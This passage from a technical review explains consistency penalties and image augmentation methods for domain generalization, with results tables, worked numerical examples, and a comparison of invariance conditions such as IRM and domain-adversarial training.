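Hendrycks and colleagues separated the effect of the penalty from that of the altered images. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common image network, in several ways and measured its error on the held-out corruptions.

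| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random sequences of alterations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| The same, with the penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended alterations | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| The same, with the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C by 15.7 points, of which training on the blended images alone accounts for 13.8. The consistency penalty accounts for the other 1.9 points, a worthwhile gain because it removes about one in seven of the errors left after augmentation. Blending the alterations helped more than adding the penalty, since blended images without the penalty gave a lower error than unblended images with it.

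*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* reports the broadest comparison on new domains, covering five benchmarks: photographs with swapped backgrounds, animals and vehicles in unfamiliar contexts, objects drawn in unfamiliar styles, camera traps at new locations, and the tumour slides from a new hospital. Training used either RandAugment or targeted augmentations, such as changes to tissue stain colour. Without augmentation, the mean score was 71.4.

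| Training | Mean score, RandAugment | Mean score, targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| KL divergence | 77.2 | 80.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Squared logit difference | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Squared feature difference | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| True-class probability matching | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| True-class logit matching | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Logit attribution matching | 78.2 | 81.1 |

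About three-quarters of the best method's gain comes from the augmented data, with either kind of augmentation. The effect of adding a consistency penalty depends on its form. With RandAugment, three of the seven penalties gave worse average results than augmentation alone. On the camera-trap photographs, matching all the logits scored 29.6, slightly below even the score without augmentation. Some of those photographs may show several animals, and if an alteration removes one of them, the stricter penalties give the model the wrong training signal.

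The smaller differences in the table may be chance. With RandAugment, the KL penalty's score on the tumour slides had a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs. This alone makes the five-benchmark mean uncertain by about 0.6 points, as much as the penalty's apparent gain. The result for logit attribution matching is firmer, because it beat plain augmentation on all five benchmarks with both kinds of augmentation. But it is the paper's own method, and on the two benchmarks where it helped most, the camera traps and the tumour slides, the researchers chose the weight of its penalty using labelled data from another unseen domain, which a developer may not have.

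The best penalty varies by dataset. On the tumour slides with targeted augmentation, the Jensen–Shannon penalty did best, at 94.8%, compared with 93.5% for logit attribution matching and 90.5% for plain augmentation. The slides have only two classes, so there are no other objects whose features a penalty could suppress by mistake.

An earlier comparison even favoured the squared logit difference. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared six penalties on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. They counted a prediction as correct only if it was right under every alteration in a family, such as rotations of up to 60 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the squared logit difference raised this score over plain augmentation from 76.5% to 79.4% for texture changes, from 49.0% to 51.1% for rotation and from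 77.7% to 83.4% for contrast. The KL penalty lowered it for texture and rotation.

The two studies test a penalty under different conditions. Wang and colleagues trained on one strong alteration, such as a 60-degree rotation, and tested on milder or related versions of it, so the simulated shift closely resembled the one in the test. Their images also showed one object each. Even so, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 86.3% to 82.0% in the texture experiment and from 81.1% to 78.1% in the rotation experiment. The squared logit difference may therefore suit cases where a developer knows the shift in advance and can accept some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

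### Why a penalty can need fewer examples

Plain augmentation and a consistency penalty use the same altered copies, so it is not obvious why one should learn more from them than the other. Yang and colleagues worked out the difference for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. There are N training examples, and their labels contain random noise of variance σ². The alterations change the inputs in d_aug of the d dimensions without affecting the right answer. With a strict consistency requirement, the expected error beyond that of the best possible model is

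(d − d_aug) σ² / N

and with plain augmentation it is

(d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the alterations. With 30 dimensions, 25 of them altered, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 0.10 under the consistency requirement. Under plain augmentation it can lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60, and the upper figure is no better than training without copies.

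An altered copy inherits its original's label, including the noise. If that label is too high, every copy's label is too high by the same amount, and a model trained without the consistency requirement may fit this error using inputs that don't matter. The consistency requirement excludes those inputs from the start, so the model has only five dimensions left to learn.

The formulas assume that alterations never change the right answer. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where they sometimes do. Plain augmentation then trains on some wrong labels, and more data does not remove the resulting error. Training with a consistency penalty uses only the labels of the original examples, so if the penalty's weight is finite and well chosen, the excess error shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

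Their experiments on CIFAR-100 agree with the first part of the theory. The penalty raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.1% with one copy of each photograph and from 69.3% to 70.3% with fifteen, so one copy with the penalty gave higher accuracy than fifteen without it. Similarly, on the swapped-background benchmark, logit attribution matching scored 88.1 with altered copies of 5% of the training images, while plain augmentation scored 87.8 with copies of all of them.

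The evidence is less favourable for alterations that change the answer. When Yang and colleagues applied ten random transformations in a row, which made some photographs hard to recognise, the penalty did worse than plain augmentation (69.0% against 69.7%). They kept the weight at 10 throughout, whereas the theory assumes the best weight for each case, so a smaller weight might have reversed the result. All these CIFAR-100 figures are for ordinary test photographs, so they show that the penalty uses data efficiently, but not that it helps in a new domain.

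### When plain augmentation leaves a shortcut

Huang and colleagues describe a case in which plain augmentation fails under a shift even with unlimited data. A model has to predict y from two inputs. The first, x, equals y apart from some noise. The second is a nuisance feature that equals y exactly in training but is zero in the new domain. The best model for the new domain gives x a weight of 1 and ignores the second input, but ordinary training produces a model that relies entirely on the nuisance feature.

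Adding altered copies in which the second input is half of y plus a little noise is a weak augmentation, because that input still carries information about the answer. With the variances that Huang and colleagues use (1 for x, 0.25 for the noise in y and 0.1 for the noise in the copies), plain augmentation gives x a weight of 0.48 and the nuisance feature 0.70. The squared error in the new domain is 0.52, about twice the minimum of 0.25. More examples would not help, because relying partly on the nuisance feature minimises the average loss over the originals and copies. A strong enough consistency penalty removes the nuisance feature, because any weight on it makes the outputs on the two versions differ.

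A test with coloured digits gave a similar result. In training, a digit's colour agreed with its label 90% of the time, while its shape agreed only 75% of the time because the researchers had corrupted a quarter of the labels. They reversed the link between colour and label in the test. Plain augmentation with randomly recoloured copies left accuracy no better than chance (50%). The originals were still in the training set, so colour agreed with the label on 70% of all the training images. With DAIR or a KL penalty on the same copies, accuracy was about 72%, close to the 75% that the corrupted labels allow.

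The penalty's share of the gain can therefore be much larger than in the AugMix experiments. On the swapped-background photographs, Huang and colleagues used copies with random backgrounds and tested the network on objects with no background. Accuracy was 44.0% with ordinary training, 56.6% with plain augmentation and 67.5% with augmentation plus a KL penalty, so the penalty added almost as much as the copies had. Plain augmentation had also lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 69.4% to 64.0%, and the penalty raised it to 70.8%.

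The advantage disappears when the augmentation is strong enough. In the regression example, plain augmentation approaches the best model as growing noise in the copies obscures the nuisance feature. Huang and colleagues saw the same with handwritten digits rotated to any angle. DAIR and the KL penalty improved on plain augmentation when the training copies covered only rotations of up to 30 degrees, but no penalty did when the copies covered all the angles in the test.

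### Dependence on the network and the training recipe

The same penalty can help one type of network and not another. In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) added AugMix's penalty to several kinds of augmentation and trained two networks of similar size on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The vision transformer relates distant parts of an image to each other from the first layer and has fewer built-in assumptions about images.

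The penalty raised the transformer's accuracy on ordinary photographs with every augmentation tested, and in many cases also raised it on corrupted photographs by close to 5%. For ResNet-50, it helped with some augmentations and hurt with others. This would make sense if the penalty teaches regularities that a convolutional network already has by design, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

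The runs with and without the penalty also differed in other ways. Networks trained without the penalty learned from one altered copy of each photograph, while those trained with it learned the label from the original and also processed two altered copies, in smaller batches and on twice as many processors. Some of the transformer's gain may come from processing more versions of each photograph.

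*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant direction in research on image corruptions. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) presents AugMix's penalty as a remedy for one side effect of augmentation, that a model's predictions may differ between versions of the same image. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) identify another side effect, that random alterations can conflict with one another and distort features the network has already learned, much as a network can forget an old task while learning a new one. Their remedy for this forgetting improved results on several benchmarks with a single training domain.

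In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) propose a penalty that needs no altered copies of the inputs. The method first estimates where in the input space the training data are dense. It then penalises a combination of how sharply the model's output curves and how fast the output changes in the direction in which the density rises most steeply. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to changes that would take an input away from realistic data.

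Kozyra and Reinert compared TASER with other methods on corrupted versions of four classification datasets, including heart recordings and CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 75.2% without any penalty and 83.5% with TASER. Penalising inconsistent predictions under small, specially chosen changes to the input gave 80.8%, slightly less than the 82.1% from a simple penalty on the model's overall sensitivity to its input. On noisy heart recordings, the consistency method did no better than training without a penalty.

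TRADES is a form of adversarial training that already includes a KL consistency penalty between each image and a worst-case altered copy. Adding TASER to TRADES without any other augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 7.4 points. When the training images included mirror images, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. With the full set of standard augmentations, TASER lowered accuracy under attack by 8.7 points and accuracy on clean images by 12.2 points.

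Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the estimate of data density did not fit the augmented images, but they did not test this separately. TASER does not compare paired examples, so the reversal is not direct evidence about consistency penalties. It does show that a penalty that helps in training without augmentation may stop helping when augmentation is added, so the most informative comparisons give both methods the same augmented images.

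## How augmentations imitate a new domain

A consistency penalty trains a model to keep its predictions stable when an augmentation changes the input, so the choice of augmentation determines which new domains the training can prepare the model for. The main families of image augmentation differ in what they alter.

| Augmentation | What it changes | What it keeps | Real shift it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
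| Colour operations | Brightness, contrast, hue | Layout and shapes | Other cameras, lighting or stains |
| Geometric operations | Position, angle, proportions | Colour and most texture | Other viewpoints or framing |
| Random convolution | Colour and fine texture | Shapes larger than the filter | Other materials or drawing techniques |
| Style transfer | Colours, textures, brushwork | Rough layout of the scene | Photographs to paintings, day to night |
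| Fourier amplitude exchange | Strength of each pattern of light and dark | Position of edges | Other contrast, sharpness or overall look |
| Feature-statistic mixing | Average and spread of a network's internal signals | Spatial pattern of those signals | Styles between those of the training domains |
| Adversarial alteration | Whatever most disturbs the current model | Whatever a constraint protects | No particular shift |
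| Image-to-image network | Whatever differs between the training domains | Content the network has learned to separate from style | More variation of the kind seen in training |
| Text-to-image generator | Anything the prompt leaves open | What the prompt or a source image fixes | New places, seasons or weather |

### Varied enough and mild enough

Since developers don't know the new domain, they need alterations that vary widely. But the alterations must be mild enough that the original's label is still correct for the altered copy.

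An alteration that imitates a new domain can also remove the difference between two classes. Male red-winged and tricoloured blackbirds are both black with a red shoulder patch, which usually has a yellow edge on the red-winged bird and a white edge on the tricoloured one. An alteration that bleaches the yellow can make a red-winged blackbird look like a tricoloured one. Plain augmentation training would still teach the model to label the bird red-winged, and a consistency penalty would teach it to ignore the colour of the edge. The same alteration would be harmless if the model only had to distinguish birds from aeroplanes.

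Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, measured both sides of this trade-off on five image collections. With only flips, crops and slight colour changes, average out-of-domain accuracy was 64.2%. Adding one random operation per image, at a random strength within the usual range, raised it to 64.7%, and a wider range raised it to 65.0%. The wider range also lowered in-domain accuracy from 84.4% to 84.0%. These differences are small, and repeated runs on single datasets often varied by more, but the differences are in the expected directions.

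### Colour and geometry

The simplest augmentations apply a fixed operation, such as rotation or a change of contrast, at a random strength. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, instead take the colours from a second, randomly chosen training image. For each of the red, green and blue channels, they compute

x′ = (x − μ) · σ₂/σ + μ₂

where x is a pixel's value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in the original image, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the second image. If a pixel has a value of 140 in a channel with mean 120 and standard deviation 20, and the second image has mean 90 and standard deviation 30, the new value is 20 × 1.5 + 90 = 120. The formula treats every pixel alike, so it cannot move or invent a cell.

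In one test, Doerrich and colleagues trained a network to tell two tissue types apart on breast cancer slides, then tested it on bowel cancer slides with a stain absent from the training slides. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 61% without augmentation, 49% with random flips, 71% with random colour changes and 87% with colour matching. On the tumour slides from the unfamiliar hospital, random colour changes did as well as colour matching (94% and 93%, against 63% without augmentation).

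Colour operations help much less when the shift is not mainly in colour. On retinal photographs from a new source, balanced accuracy was 22% without augmentation and 21% with colour matching, which is close to chance for five classes. Doerrich and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance and also note that colour matching does not imitate differences in resolution or anatomy. Removing colour lowered accuracy on blood cells from 31% to 10%, presumably because colour helps identify the cell type.

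### Random convolutions

A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, draw the weights at random to scramble an image's texture:

1. The program picks a filter width k from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels.
2. It draws 9k² weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²). The variance keeps the new pixel values on roughly the same scale as the old ones.
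3. It computes each output channel c at each position p as x′_c(p) = Σ w_cb(d) · x_b(p + d), where b runs over the three input channels and d over the k × k neighbourhood.
4. In one variant, it blends the result with the original image in a random proportion, as AugMix does.

When the filter width k is 1, the new red value of a pixel is a random mixture of its old red, green and blue values. Areas that shared a colour still share one, so outlines remain. A wider filter also mixes neighbouring pixels, which disrupts patterns smaller than the filter but preserves larger shapes.

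Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested it on four other collections of digits, including photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy was 53.5% with ordinary training and 57.0% with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. When one training image in ten went through a random convolution of width 1, accuracy rose to 69.2%. Wider filters and a consistency penalty raised accuracy further. But they chose their settings using average accuracy on those same four collections, which a developer facing an unknown domain could not do.

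*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that accuracy in new domains drops sharply as random convolution filters get wider, because large filters distort what the image depicts. To avoid this, it applies blocks of random convolutions progressively.

### Style transfer and Fourier amplitudes

Style transfer uses a neural network to redraw one image with the colours and textures of another. Yue and colleagues used it on street scenes, and *Style Augmentation* (2018) applies random styles to training images more generally. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to rely on texture, and the aim is to make them use shape instead.

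A network that redraws an image may also alter its content. Doerrich and colleagues compared 13 style-transfer networks with colour matching on medical images, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Artistic methods scored between 0.42 and 0.70, methods made for medical images between 0.67 and 0.81, methods made for realistic photographs 0.81 and 0.83, and colour matching 0.84. Colour matching does not change the layout, so colour changes alone can lower the index to 0.84, and the photographic methods may have done little or no structural damage. The index also does not measure how often the correct diagnosis changed.

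Fourier methods separate style from content with a formula in place of a trained network. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, assume that the phases carry the object and the amplitudes carry much of the style. They blend the amplitudes of two images,

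A_mix = (1 − m) · A₁ + m · A₂

where m is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. They then combine A_mix with the phases of the first image and transform back.

The effect can be seen in a two-pixel image, whose transform is the sum of the pixels and their difference. Suppose the first image is (6, 2), with sum 8 and difference 4, and the second is (1, 11), with sum 12 and difference −10. The amplitudes are the sizes of these numbers, and the phases are their signs. With m = 0.5, the blended amplitudes are 10 and 7. Keeping the first image's signs, which are both positive, gives (8.5, 1.5), which is still brighter on the left but has more contrast. Averaging the pixels directly would give (3.5, 6.5), which is brighter on the right.

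Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested their assumption on PACS, a collection of about 10,000 images showing seven kinds of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on another. Training on images rebuilt from phases alone gave higher accuracy than training on the original images in 10 of the 12 pairings, and training on amplitudes alone gave lower accuracy in 11. The two exceptions for phases were tests on photographs. In one of them, networks trained on the phases of cartoons scored 11.5 points lower than networks trained on the original cartoons, so the amplitudes hold some useful information too.

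In the main experiment, the researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 79.9% without the augmentation, 82.3% when they swapped only the amplitudes of the broadest waves, 82.8% when they swapped all of them, and 83.4% when they blended all of them. They suggest that the partial swap leaves too much of the style in place, while the full swap is too strong to learn from. The best strength also depends on the data. They let m go up to 1 on PACS but only to 0.2 on Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object.

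In *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, Xu and Tian (2023) choose what to blend based on the domains and classes of the two images. For images from the same domain, they blend the phases and, if the classes differ, also blend the labels in the same proportion. For images that differ in both domain and class, they blend only the amplitudes, because changing everything at once produces examples that are too hard to learn.

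### Mixing styles inside the network

A convolutional network's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Each channel of a layer records how strongly one such pattern appears at each place in the image, and the mean and standard deviation of these values reflect the image's style. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) mix these statistics between two training images:

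f′ = σ_mix · (f − μ₁)/σ₁ + μ_mix

μ_mix = m · μ₁ + (1 − m) · μ₂ and σ_mix = m · σ₁ + (1 − m) · σ₂

This is the colour-matching formula applied to features instead of pixel values, with the mean and standard deviation blended rather than fully replaced. Suppose a channel has the values 1 and 3, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, and the same channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the second image. With m = 0.5, the blended mean is 6 and the blended standard deviation is 2, so the new values are 4 and 8. The method needs little computation because the program doesn't have to produce an altered picture.

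MixStyle's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the layers where it is applied. On PACS, accuracy was 79.5% without MixStyle and 82.8% when Zhou and colleagues applied it after the first three of the network's four blocks. When they also applied it after the last block, accuracy fell to 75.6%. They found that the last block's features mostly encode the class, so mixing them probably corrupts the evidence for the label.

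MixStyle also performs worse on harder datasets. In figures that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues collected from earlier comparisons, it scored 1.0 point above ordinary training on PACS, but 7.2 points below on Office-Home and 10.0 points below on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Feature statistics depend on an image's content as well as its style, and disturbing them may do more harm when there are many similar classes.

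Blending two styles can only produce a style between them. Jeon, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, generate styles outside that range by drawing new feature means and standard deviations from a normal distribution whose variance they can enlarge. To keep the label valid, they split the features into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes. They restyle only the blurred version, then add back the detail, which carries most of the information about shape.

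### Networks that generate new versions

All these methods depend on someone's guess about which differences are superficial. An image-to-image network can instead learn the differences from the training domains. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, train a network that splits an image into its content and a code for the domain. They replace the code with a random one and reassemble the image to get an altered copy, then use a KL penalty to keep the classifier's outputs on the two versions close. When the training data were coloured digits, the network learned to turn a red 5 into a green one without anyone specifying colour as the nuisance feature.

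On the tumour slides from the unfamiliar hospital, this method raised accuracy from 73.3% to 94.8%. Robey and colleagues also tried making the copies with random colour changes and with RandAugment, and both did worse. On satellite images, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%. On PACS, it rose by 10.4 points on sketches and fell by 2.6 on paintings.

However, a learned network may not have been necessary for the slides. Doerrich and colleagues reached 94% at the same hospital with random colour changes alone, although they used a different classifier and four training hospitals instead of three. An image-to-image network also learns only from the training domains, so it has no examples of variation that is missing from all of them.

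Text-to-image generators can produce images outside the training domains because they have learned from huge collections of captioned pictures. A developer can request a prairie chicken on rocks even if every training photograph shows one in grass. *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (2024) compares three ways of doing this: generating the picture from text alone, reworking an existing photograph, and inpainting, which redraws only a chosen part of it. Its own method varies the background while changing the animal as little as possible. This protects the label, because when a picture is generated from text alone, only the prompt guides which species appears.

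A prompt that changes the bird itself is riskier. *SUB* (2025), a test set for models that recognise objects from named attributes, uses a generator to make pictures of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a downy woodpecker with a red breast. People then judged separately whether each picture showed the new attribute and whether it still looked like the original species. If the generator leaves the breast white, it has simulated no shift, and if it draws some other red-breasted bird, the label is wrong. The rate of wrong labels will depend on the generator, the prompt and how similar the classes are, so developers need people to check a sample of the pictures for each new task.

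### Random alterations or the worst one

Most of these methods choose alterations at random, but adversarial methods search for the ones the current model handles worst. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, repeatedly add examples from a fictitious domain that is hard for the model but whose features are close to those of the training data. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) searches for domains that differ more from the training data, with a constraint meant to preserve each image's meaning.

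A fictitious domain can be hard without resembling a real one. In the digits test by Xu, Liu and colleagues, randomly recolouring one image in ten gave an average accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 54.6% for the method of Volpi and colleagues and 59.5% for the 2020 method.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, had more success by searching only among geometric changes. A small network chooses six numbers that determine how to shift, rotate, stretch or slant the image. This network learns to maximise the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on the two versions of the image, while the classifier learns to minimise it. The figures below are average accuracies on PACS, all with a consistency penalty.

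| Alterations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random geometric | 75.5% |
| Worst-case geometric | 76.2% |
| Random colour | 76.4% |
| Random colour and random geometric | 76.5% |
| Random colour and worst-case geometric | 77.4% |

Searching added 0.7 to 1.0 points over random sampling, a modest gain measured over three runs of each experiment. The search works only for operations that gradients can pass through, so Xiao and colleagues left the colour operations random. When they gave the adversarial part too much weight, accuracy fell, perhaps because the distortions became too extreme.

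Worst-case search also makes an augmentation more likely to change the correct label, because one of the most effective ways to change a good classifier's prediction is to turn the object into something else. An unconstrained search selects for such images, which random sampling produces only occasionally.

### Rejecting extreme augmentations

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues try to keep the variety of strong alterations without the damage. For each training image, their program makes a mild copy and a strong one, and then decides which to use. It consults two versions of the classifier, the current one and a mean teacher with averaged weights, and gives each copy a reward:

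R = (1 − w) · ℓ_current − w · ℓ_average

Here ℓ_current and ℓ_average are the two versions' classification losses on the copy, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A copy gets a high reward if the current classifier classifies it poorly but the more stable average still classifies it well. The program uses the strong copy if its reward is at least as high as the mild copy's.

When w = 0.5, the reward is half the first loss minus half the second. A mild copy with losses of 0.3 and 0.2 therefore has a reward of 0.05. A strong copy with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 has a reward of 0.75, so the program accepts it. If the alteration has made the object unrecognisable, the losses might be 3.0 and 3.5. The reward is then −0.25, and the program uses the mild copy instead.

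Over the five datasets, this rule raised out-of-domain accuracy only from 65.0% to 65.2%. In-domain accuracy rose more, from 84.0% to 84.5%, which made up for the loss caused by the wider range of alterations. An otherwise identical variant that used the averaged weights as the final classifier reached 67.0% out of domain, so the extra 1.8 points came from the averaging. On PACS, the rule chose strong and mild copies about equally often for photographs and paintings, but chose strong ones more often for cartoons and sketches, which look less like the photographs used to pretrain the network.

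The rule can only test a copy against the features the classifier already uses. If the averaged classifier identifies tumours partly by the shade of the stain, a harmlessly recoloured slide will produce a high loss, and the program may discard the copy that would have corrected the mistake. The rule will also accept a copy in which a change to the edge of a blackbird's shoulder patch has made it look like another species, if the classifier does not use that edge.

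## How consistency relates to invariance learning

Consistency training is one of several ways to make a model "invariant", but researchers use that word for different conditions. It can mean that the model gives the same output for both members of each pair of examples, or that the distribution of its features, the best classifier on those features, or its error is the same across domains. Some networks also have a symmetry built into their architecture. These conditions require different data, and a model can satisfy one while violating another.

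### Digits with a misleading colour

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced the coloured-digit test with two training domains. They labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as class 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as class 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. In the training domains, they coloured most class 1 digits red and most class 0 digits green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in training domain A and 90% in training domain B, but only 10% in the test domain.

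A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. One given the digits without colour scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

Two idealised classifiers help to compare the definitions. A shape classifier recognises every digit and ignores its colour, so it is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. A colour classifier only checks whether the digit is red, and is wrong 20% of the time in A, 10% in B and 90% in the test domain.

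### What each definition requires

Consistency training aims for f(x) = f(x′) for every example x and its altered copy x′. If the alteration swaps red and green, the colour classifier violates this condition on every pair. The method needs only one training domain and no record of where each example came from, but the developer has to know that colour is a nuisance feature and be able to change it.

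The same knowledge can be built into the architecture. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) gives the usual definition of invariance, f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the combination of any two. For example, swapping red and green forms a group together with leaving the image unchanged. A network that first discards colour satisfies the definition on every image, whereas a penalty only encourages invariance on the training pairs. Such networks are hard to design for most alterations, and an exact symmetry can be too broad, as when a network that ignores all rotations cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

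Domain-adversarial training instead aims for equal feature distributions, P_A(Φ(X)) = P_B(Φ(X)), where Φ(X) is the features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describe adding a second classifier that predicts each example's domain from its features. A gradient reversal layer passes the features to this classifier unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. Each update therefore improves the domain classifier while making the features less useful to it. Training needs domain-labelled inputs from every domain, but class labels from only one.

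On the coloured digits, this condition does not exclude the colour classifier. The two classes are about equally common, so about half the digits are red in every domain, however well colour predicts the label. In tests by Robey and colleagues, domain-adversarial networks scored 10.0% in the domain with reversed colours. A stricter version, which compares distributions within each class, does exclude the colour classifier, because 80% of class 1 digits are red in A and 90% in B. Yet a network trained with the stricter version scored 9.9%, so choosing a suitable condition does not guarantee that training will satisfy it.

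Invariant risk minimisation concerns the relation between features and labels. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every domain. With the usual loss functions, this means that

E_A[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_B[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every feature value h that occurs in both domains. A red digit belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B, so colour violates the condition. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise a penalised loss instead:

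Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here R_e is the risk, or average loss, in domain e, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. If a slightly different w would lower the loss in some domain, the model is not optimal there. Suppose labels and colours take the values +1 and −1, and the model predicts 0.7 times the colour. With squared error, the derivative is 2 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.14 in A and 2 × 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.14 in B, so the best multiplier is below 1 in A and above 1 in B. For a model that predicts 0.5 times the shape, the derivative is zero in both domains.

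Networks trained with this penalty scored 66.9% in the test domain, although nobody had specified colour as the nuisance. The method needs labelled examples from at least two domains, and the misleading correlation must differ between them. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both A and B, the colour classifier would have satisfied the condition.

The result is also fragile. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, which used a different implementation and chose settings by holding out training domains, invariant risk minimisation scored only 23.1% with reversed colours (standard deviation 10.7 points). *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds that the penalised version learns the same predictor as the exact one in this setting. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that the penalty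 finds an invariant predictor covers only linear models trained on enough domains that vary sufficiently.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler condition, R_A(f) = R_B(f). The shape classifier satisfies it, with 25% error in both domains, but the colour classifier does not. One version of the method penalises the variance of the risks. Another minimises their worst weighted combination, with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative.

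With weights of 2 for A and −1 for B, the colour classifier's combined error is 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, the error it would have in a domain where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time. The shape classifier's error stays at 0.25, so it becomes the better choice. Without negative weights, the colour classifier's worst error would be 0.20, and the method would choose it instead. The method therefore relies on the new domain differing from the training domains in the same ways that they differ from one another, though possibly by much more.

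| Condition | Does the colour classifier satisfy it? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same output on paired examples | No | A known alteration; one domain is enough |
| Symmetry in the architecture | No | A known symmetry and a design that enforces it |
| Same feature distribution in A and B | Yes | Inputs from several domains, marked by domain |
| Same feature distribution within each class | No | Labelled examples from several domains, marked by domain |
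| Same optimal classifier in A and B | No | The same, with nuisance correlations that differ |
| Equal risk in A and B | No | The same, with nuisance correlations that differ |

### Cases where the conditions disagree

Matching feature distributions across domains becomes harmful when class frequencies differ between them. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a class that makes up half of one domain and 90% of another. A perfect shape classifier would be consistent on every recoloured pair, but its feature distributions would differ because the mix of digits differs. Forcing them to match makes the model predict the class equally often in both domains. If it predicts the class half the time, it misclassifies at least 40% of the examples in the second domain, so its best possible accuracy there is 60%, not the 20% that Arjovsky and colleagues state.

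Invariant risk minimisation helps little when the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out, features that copy the input then already satisfy the method's invariance condition, and so does any predictor. The tumour slides are closer to this case than the coloured digits are, since changing the dye does not change whether tissue is cancerous. Robey and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation scored 60.9% at the unfamiliar hospital and ordinary training 73.3%, though with standard deviations of 15.3 and 9.9 points. Networks trained with invariant risk minimisation were also much less consistent under simulated changes of hospital than networks trained for consistency.

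Equal risk is the wrong aim when some domains are noisier than others. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure, and random measurement error has a variance of 100 at one hospital and 25 at another. Even the best model has a higher squared error at the first hospital. That model satisfies the condition of invariant risk minimisation, because the average reading for a given patient is the same at both hospitals, but it violates equal risk. A strong penalty on the difference in error between the hospitals could worsen predictions at the second without improving them at the first.

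### From paired examples to matching distributions

If a model's features are exactly equal for every original example and its simulated copy, the originals and copies have the same feature distribution, because an original's features fall in any given set exactly when its copy's do. Each pair also shares a label, so the joint distribution of features and labels is the same. The feature distributions within each class, the optimal classifier and the risk are therefore equal too. Pairwise consistency of the features thus implies all the other conditions that compare domains, but only between the original domain and its simulated copy. All of these conditions may still fail for a real domain that the simulation does not reproduce.

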